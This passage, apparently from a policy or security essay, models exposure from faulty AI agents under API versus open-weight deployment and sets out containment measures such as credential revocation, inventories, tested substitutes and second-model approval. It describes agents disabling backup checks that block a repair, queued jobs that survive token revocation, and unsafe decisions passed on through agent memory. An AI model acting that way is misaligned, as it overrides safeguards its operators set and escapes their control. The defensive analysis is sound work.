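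Other figures from the same Verizon report look worse. According to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*, the median time to fully patch a flaw was 43 days, up from 32 the year before. Abbasi gives a median of 9 days from detection to closure. Qualys presumably counts each affected machine, while Verizon seems to measure how long an organisation takes to complete the whole repair. A half-life of 43 days would give an exposure of about 15,000.

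Patching software could be faster or slower than replacing a model. Software vendors usually supply a finished fix, and many firms have tools that list the machines that need it. The owner of an unlabelled derivative is unlikely to have either. But a firm can cancel an agent's password without waiting for a fix, which matters because fixes can be slow even for the software around agents. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) followed 53 flaws in programs that connect agents to tools. Maintainers took an average of 37.3 days to fix the flaws they fixed, and the unfixed ones had been public for an average of 92.3 days. If every owner of an open model waited 37 days for a corrected version before doing anything, the exposure in the main example would rise to about 27,400.

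The table varies the time to notice a fault and the half-life. All figures are in foothold-days.

| Days to notice | API | Open, half-life 7 days | Open, half-life 18.5 days | Open, half-life 60 days | Open, half-life 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 2,800 | 6,100 | 18,100 | 52,700 |
| 10 | 2,200 | 4,600 | 7,900 | 19,900 | 54,500 |
| 30 | 6,200 | 8,600 | 11,900 | 23,900 | 58,500 |
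| 90 | 18,200 | 20,600 | 23,900 | 35,900 | 70,500 |

The API exposure is lower in every case, but the advantage ranges from more than a hundredfold to about 13 per cent. A central off switch helps most when people notice faults quickly. If a fault goes unnoticed for three months, most of the API exposure has built up before anyone knows to use the switch.

Each row assumes that people notice the fault equally fast in both cases. They may not, since an API provider sees its customers' traffic, while outsiders can examine open weights. If outsiders noticed the open-weight fault after 10 days, the API fault would have to go unnoticed for about 99 days for the two exposures to be equal, or 22 days if the half-life were 7 days.

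### When a central off switch doesn't help

Foothold-days treat every day as equally harmful. But an agent can destroy a database only once, and it may do so on the first day. Suppose each usable foothold has a fixed daily chance of serious damage. With the original times and a 60-day half-life, the expected numbers of damaged footholds are:

| Daily chance of damage | API | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
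| 0.1% | 2 | 18 |
| 1% | 21 | 106 |
| 10% | 137 | 195 |
| 100% | 200 | 200 |

If all the harm happens before anyone notices, being able to switch off an API-served model gives it no advantage over an open-weight one. This is most likely when an attacker triggers the fault on purpose. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that AI has cut the time it takes to attack software flaws from months to hours. An off switch is more useful against a fault that does damage only occasionally, such as an agent skipping a check that rarely matters.

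The API advantage also depends on the provider being able and willing to act. If the provider does nothing and its customers respond as slowly as the owners of open models, exposure is 19,900 for both API and open models. Acting late still helps. In the main example, the provider could wait almost 90 days after noticing the problem before the API advantage disappeared. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the provider never acts, the expected API exposure rises to about 4,000.

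Finally, the central channel itself can fail. In the worked economy, a bad update or filter could reach 300 footholds. The open-weight arrangement costs about 17,700 more foothold-days per model fault, so channel failures would have to add

17,700 / 300 ≈ 59 days

for each model fault before the API arrangement was worse. That is about four failures as long as Claude Code's memory bug, each reaching every foothold. With a half-life of 18.5 days for open models the threshold falls to 19 days, and with 7 days it falls to 8. An intruder who controlled the channel might need only hours to use all 300 footholds, and counting days would badly understate the damage.

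### The open letter of July 2026 and Amodei's reply

The technology industry argued over much the same assumptions in July 2026, after reports that American officials were considering banning businesses from using Chinese open-weight models. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July on Microsoft's website, urged policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models. It had more than 270 signatories by 3 August. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led the effort, and that Anthropic was the only frontier lab to decline to sign.

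The signatories argue that closed models can suffer breaches, or fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. Relying on a few of them creates "a small number of single points of failure". With open weights, many researchers can look for flaws and develop safeguards. The signatories concede that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

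Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July in a statement Anthropic published. He wrote that the company had never advocated banning open-weight models, and he agreed that they widen access, strengthen competition and give customers more control. But he considers them potentially riskier than closed models, because it is very hard to apply guardrails to them or monitor their use, and nobody can withdraw them after release. He doubts that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

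Both sides had money at stake. Among the signatories, Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs models, and Together AI, Baseten and Fireworks AI sell access to open models. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Amodei was answering accusations that the company wanted a ban to protect its business. OpenAI and Google signed although they sell closed models too. Notion and Netlify, which had lost access to Fable 5 six weeks earlier, also signed.

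Both sides accept that released weights can't be recalled, so they disagree mostly about the other inputs. The signatories' conclusion that open weights are safer in this respect holds only if deployers install fixes quickly and at least one of the following is true: central channels fail often or badly, providers miss faults that outsiders would find, or providers refuse to act. Open weights remove the single points of failure only if firms spread their access over several open models with different faults. If most firms pick one popular family, that family is a single point of failure that nobody can shut off centrally.

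Amodei's worry about withdrawal matters as much as it does in the main example only if the provider notices the fault and acts on it, much of the harm comes after that, and the slowest deployers take a long time to replace the model. The patching data suggest that they would, although the data are about software, not models.

He writes that banning American businesses from using open models would do nothing about cyberattacks, biological attacks or alignment problems, because bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. This argument works for deliberate misuse but is weaker for the faults considered here, because a legitimate business can give a misaligned model access to its payment system without meaning any harm, as the 400 shops in the earlier example did. A ban could reduce this exposure, though it would also stop businesses from using sound models.

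His proposal for testing looks stronger. In the main example, catching a fault before release prevents 2,200 foothold-days of exposure for an API model and 19,900 for an open one, so a test that catches the fault is worth about nine times as much for an open model.

### Controls outside the model

Deployers can act before this argument is settled. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (October 2026), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argues that companies should treat both closed and open-weight frontier models as insider risks, much as they treat employees with powerful access. He wants the controls on what a model can reach and do to sit outside the model. One of these controls, which he compares to an emergency brake, would always let an authorised person pause or shut down a model in the middle of a task.

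The idea wasn't entirely new. In June, *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) had argued that misaligned models inside government agencies could pose the same insider risks as staff, and that agencies' policies had not caught up. Microsoft sells both models and the security tools that firms might buy to follow Nadella's advice. Still, Constantin (2026) reports in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* that Nadella also says a provider's assurances don't relieve the customer of responsibility, which is awkward for a provider to say.

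The most direct way to stop an agent is to revoke its credentials. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that this doesn't require the agent's cooperation, and that a suitable system can invalidate the credentials of any sub-agents at the same time. A firm can also withdraw only some of an agent's access. *Beyond Zero* (2026) describes a sales agent that tries to open a sensitive strategy document. A system that compares the request with the agent's usual work can reduce the agent's access until the security team has investigated.

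Revoking an agent's token may not be enough to contain it. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a case in which an agent has already queued a job at another company. The operator cancels the task, revokes the agent's token and sees its program exit, but a remote worker can still carry out the job because the queue has accepted it. Access can also survive in scheduled jobs, or in credentials that the agent passed on before the revocation.

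Zhu and Wang's remedy first stops new access from being created under the old authority. Each system that can carry out the agent's actions then installs a barrier against requests that rely on that authority. Finally, the operator accounts for everything that was in transit. If a system can't show what it still holds, the result is "indeterminate", and waiting longer doesn't make it a success. In their small test suite, a scheduled action still went through when the task was only cancelled or the authority was only cut off, but cutting off the authority and installing the barrier together blocked it. Many firms' suppliers won't offer such barriers, so a firm should at least know which outside services its agents can send work to. No form of revocation undoes what the agent has already done.

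Stopping an agent can also cause damage. If it is halfway through moving a customer database, for example, stopping it may leave the data split between two systems. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises stopping ongoing harm first and making containment reversible. For some agents, this may mean switching their tools to read-only access.

### Limits before an incident

A firm can reduce its exposure to undiscovered faults by giving agents less access. CISA (2026) announced joint guidance on agents with the NSA and the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. According to the summary in *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026), the agencies recommend that organisations never give agents broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems, and use them only for low-risk tasks. A firm that followed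 this strictly couldn't let an agent repair its live payment database, but many firms will decide that the savings are worth some risk.

These firms can still limit how long the access lasts. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends that firms register each agent with a named owner, and favours narrow, short-lived rights. It also lists a change of model as a reason to revoke an agent's access, which would make a firm review the agent when a supplier replaces the underlying model.

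Expiry dates on credentials are especially useful when some owners take a long time to replace a flawed model. If every credential expires within 30 days of the warning, and owners renew it only for a sound model, the open-weight exposure in the main example falls from 19,900 foothold-days to about 7,700. A seven-day limit cuts it to about 3,900. The saving disappears if the firm's software renews credentials automatically, and a busy engineer may well set it up that way.

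Expiry also protects firms that never hear the warning, as long as renewal requires someone to check the model. A firm needs an inventory of its AI systems to make that check and to respond quickly. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) includes such an inventory among the preparations in its incident-response framework. The inventory should list each agent's model and version, its host, its rights and the person who can turn it off. If the model is a derivative, the inventory should also name its base model.

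The hardest models to inventory are those inside other companies' products. In IANS's *Anthropic Shuts Off Access to Flagship AI Models After U.S. Order* (2026), the security adviser George Gerchow warns that five or six of a firm's software suppliers may all depend on the same model. A firm that thinks it has six independent suppliers may lose all six at once, or give one faulty model six sets of credentials. IANS recommends contracts that require suppliers to disclose when their models are changed, suspended or restricted. A small customer may have little power to demand such a clause. If a supplier refuses to name its model, the customer can at least keep that product away from its most sensitive systems.

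### A substitute that has passed a test

After cancelling an agent's keys, a firm can restore the service the same day if it has already tested another model on the agent's work. Most projects in Kim's study of retired models evidently had no replacement ready. IANS recommends designing applications so that a firm can change the model without major rework.

The test should include the kind of situation that caused the trouble as well as ordinary tasks. For the repair agent, an engineer could make a backup check fail in a copy of the database and see whether the substitute disables the check. A model from another developer is usually a better substitute than a newer version of the faulty one, although rival models share some mistakes.

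A sound substitute can also repeat unsafe decisions recorded in its predecessor's notes. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested agents whose memory still contained a firm's revoked policies. In 62 runs, the first agent made an unsafe decision and recorded it in a journal. In 42 of those runs, a second agent repeated the decision when answering an ordinary question about operations. Reading the journal was enough to cause this, even without seeing the revoked policy. Filtering what the second agent read reduced the number of runs with a repeated decision from 42 to 13.

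Matsuoka (2026) points out in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that replacing only the model after an attack leaves any malicious add-on in place, and that restoring an old backup may bring back stored instructions that caused the problem. The firm should therefore start the substitute with clean notes and settings and copy over old ones only after someone has checked them.

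### One firm's first day

Suppose one of the 400 shops has an agent that repairs its payment database, another that issues small refunds, and an accounting product with a built-in AI agent. At 9:00 on a Tuesday, the shop receives a warning that a certain model turns off backup checks when they block a repair. The on-call engineer looks up the model in the inventory and finds that the repair agent uses it.

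The first hour should be about the same whoever controls the weights. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, advises a firm that suspects a compromise to revoke the agent's credentials, block its outbound traffic, freeze its queues and preserve the logs and memory. The engineer does this and saves a copy of the agent's workspace before restarting anything. She then checks whether last night's backup exists and can be restored. By 10:00, the repair agent can do no more damage through any access she knows about. The next steps depend on who controls the weights.

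**A closed model through its developer's API.** The provider may have switched off the model at 8:30. If so, the engineer finds a page of error messages, but she still has to revoke the password because the clean-up script the agent scheduled for noon could still run. If the provider hasn't acted, she blocks the model herself. She asks the provider whether it has logged the same behaviour at other firms, since she can see only her own firm's logs. The provider suggests an older version as a replacement, but that version may have the same fault, so she gives it no access until it passes the staged backup test.

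**Open weights on a commercial host.** The engineer blocks the connection to the host and reports what she found, so the host can warn or cut off its other customers. Moving to another host that serves the same model wouldn't help. If the shop supplied its own fine-tuned version, she also needs to tell the host which base model it came from, because the host may not know that the warning covers it.

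If the shop runs open weights on its own machines, nobody outside will stop the model, so the engineer shuts down the server herself. She then searches for other copies and finds one on a test machine that still has a valid database password. This takes until early afternoon. However, she has the exact weights that caused the fault, and can keep them on an isolated machine to replay the agent's decisions. With an API, the provider might already have changed or removed the model.

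**A model inside a supplier's product.** The inventory doesn't list a model for the accounting product, so the engineer asks the supplier which model it uses and when that last changed. By 17:00 the supplier hasn't replied. The owner must either go without automated accounts for the evening or leave an agent that might have the fault running overnight. Because the product can change payment records, the engineer cancels its key until the supplier answers. If the contract had required the supplier to disclose this information, the check would have taken about five minutes.

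Meanwhile, the refund agent keeps working because it runs on a different model. In the afternoon, a tested substitute takes over the repair agent's simpler jobs. It has read-only access at first, and a person approves any change to the live database. If the shop had no substitute, two engineers would do the repairs by hand until it chose one.

A prepared firm like this achieves containment about an hour after it hears the warning under every arrangement, except for copies and products missing from its inventory. If half of the 200 open-weight footholds were at firms that cut them off within a day of the warning, and the other half still had a 60-day half-life, the exposure would fall from 19,900 foothold-days to about 11,400. Nearly 90 per cent of the remaining exposure would come from the unprepared half.

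### Running several models

Nadella also recommends against depending on only one model for an important outcome. Splitting agents between models reduces how many agents one fault affects, but it doesn't reduce the average exposure. Suppose each model has one serious fault a year. If 200 footholds use one API model, the yearly exposure is 2,200 foothold-days. If 100 use one API model and 100 use another, each fault causes 1,100 foothold-days, and the total is still 2,200. Splitting does mean that fewer firms need help at the same time.

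Each additional model also adds work, because someone has to test it, follow warnings about it and watch its behaviour. If splitting the same staff between two models raises the time to notice a fault from 10 days to 14, the yearly exposure rises to 3,000. The chance that at least one model fails when a trigger arrives also rises, from 10 to 19 per cent in the earlier example with two independent models.

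Mixing closed and open models protects against losing the central channel, because agents on open weights keep working when a government order or an outage stops the API model. But if half of the 200 footholds are on each kind and each model has one fault a year, the exposure is about 11,100 foothold-days, five times that of the all-API case. Most of that exposure comes from the slow replacement of open-weight copies, so the mixture makes most sense for firms that can replace their own copies quickly.

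A firm can also use a second model to approve the first one's most dangerous actions, though this protects less if the two tend to fail together. Nadella accepts that models should test one another, but warns that this can leave one opaque system monitoring another. A fixed rule that no agent may disable a backup check would protect the shop against this fault without a second model. A second model is more useful for actions that are hard to cover with a rule.

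For many firms, the best backup may be a second model that holds no credentials. It adds no privileged access until it is needed, and the firm can test it on copies of its systems whenever either model changes. The firm should have keys ready to issue, with the same limits as the first model's, and staff who have practised issuing them.
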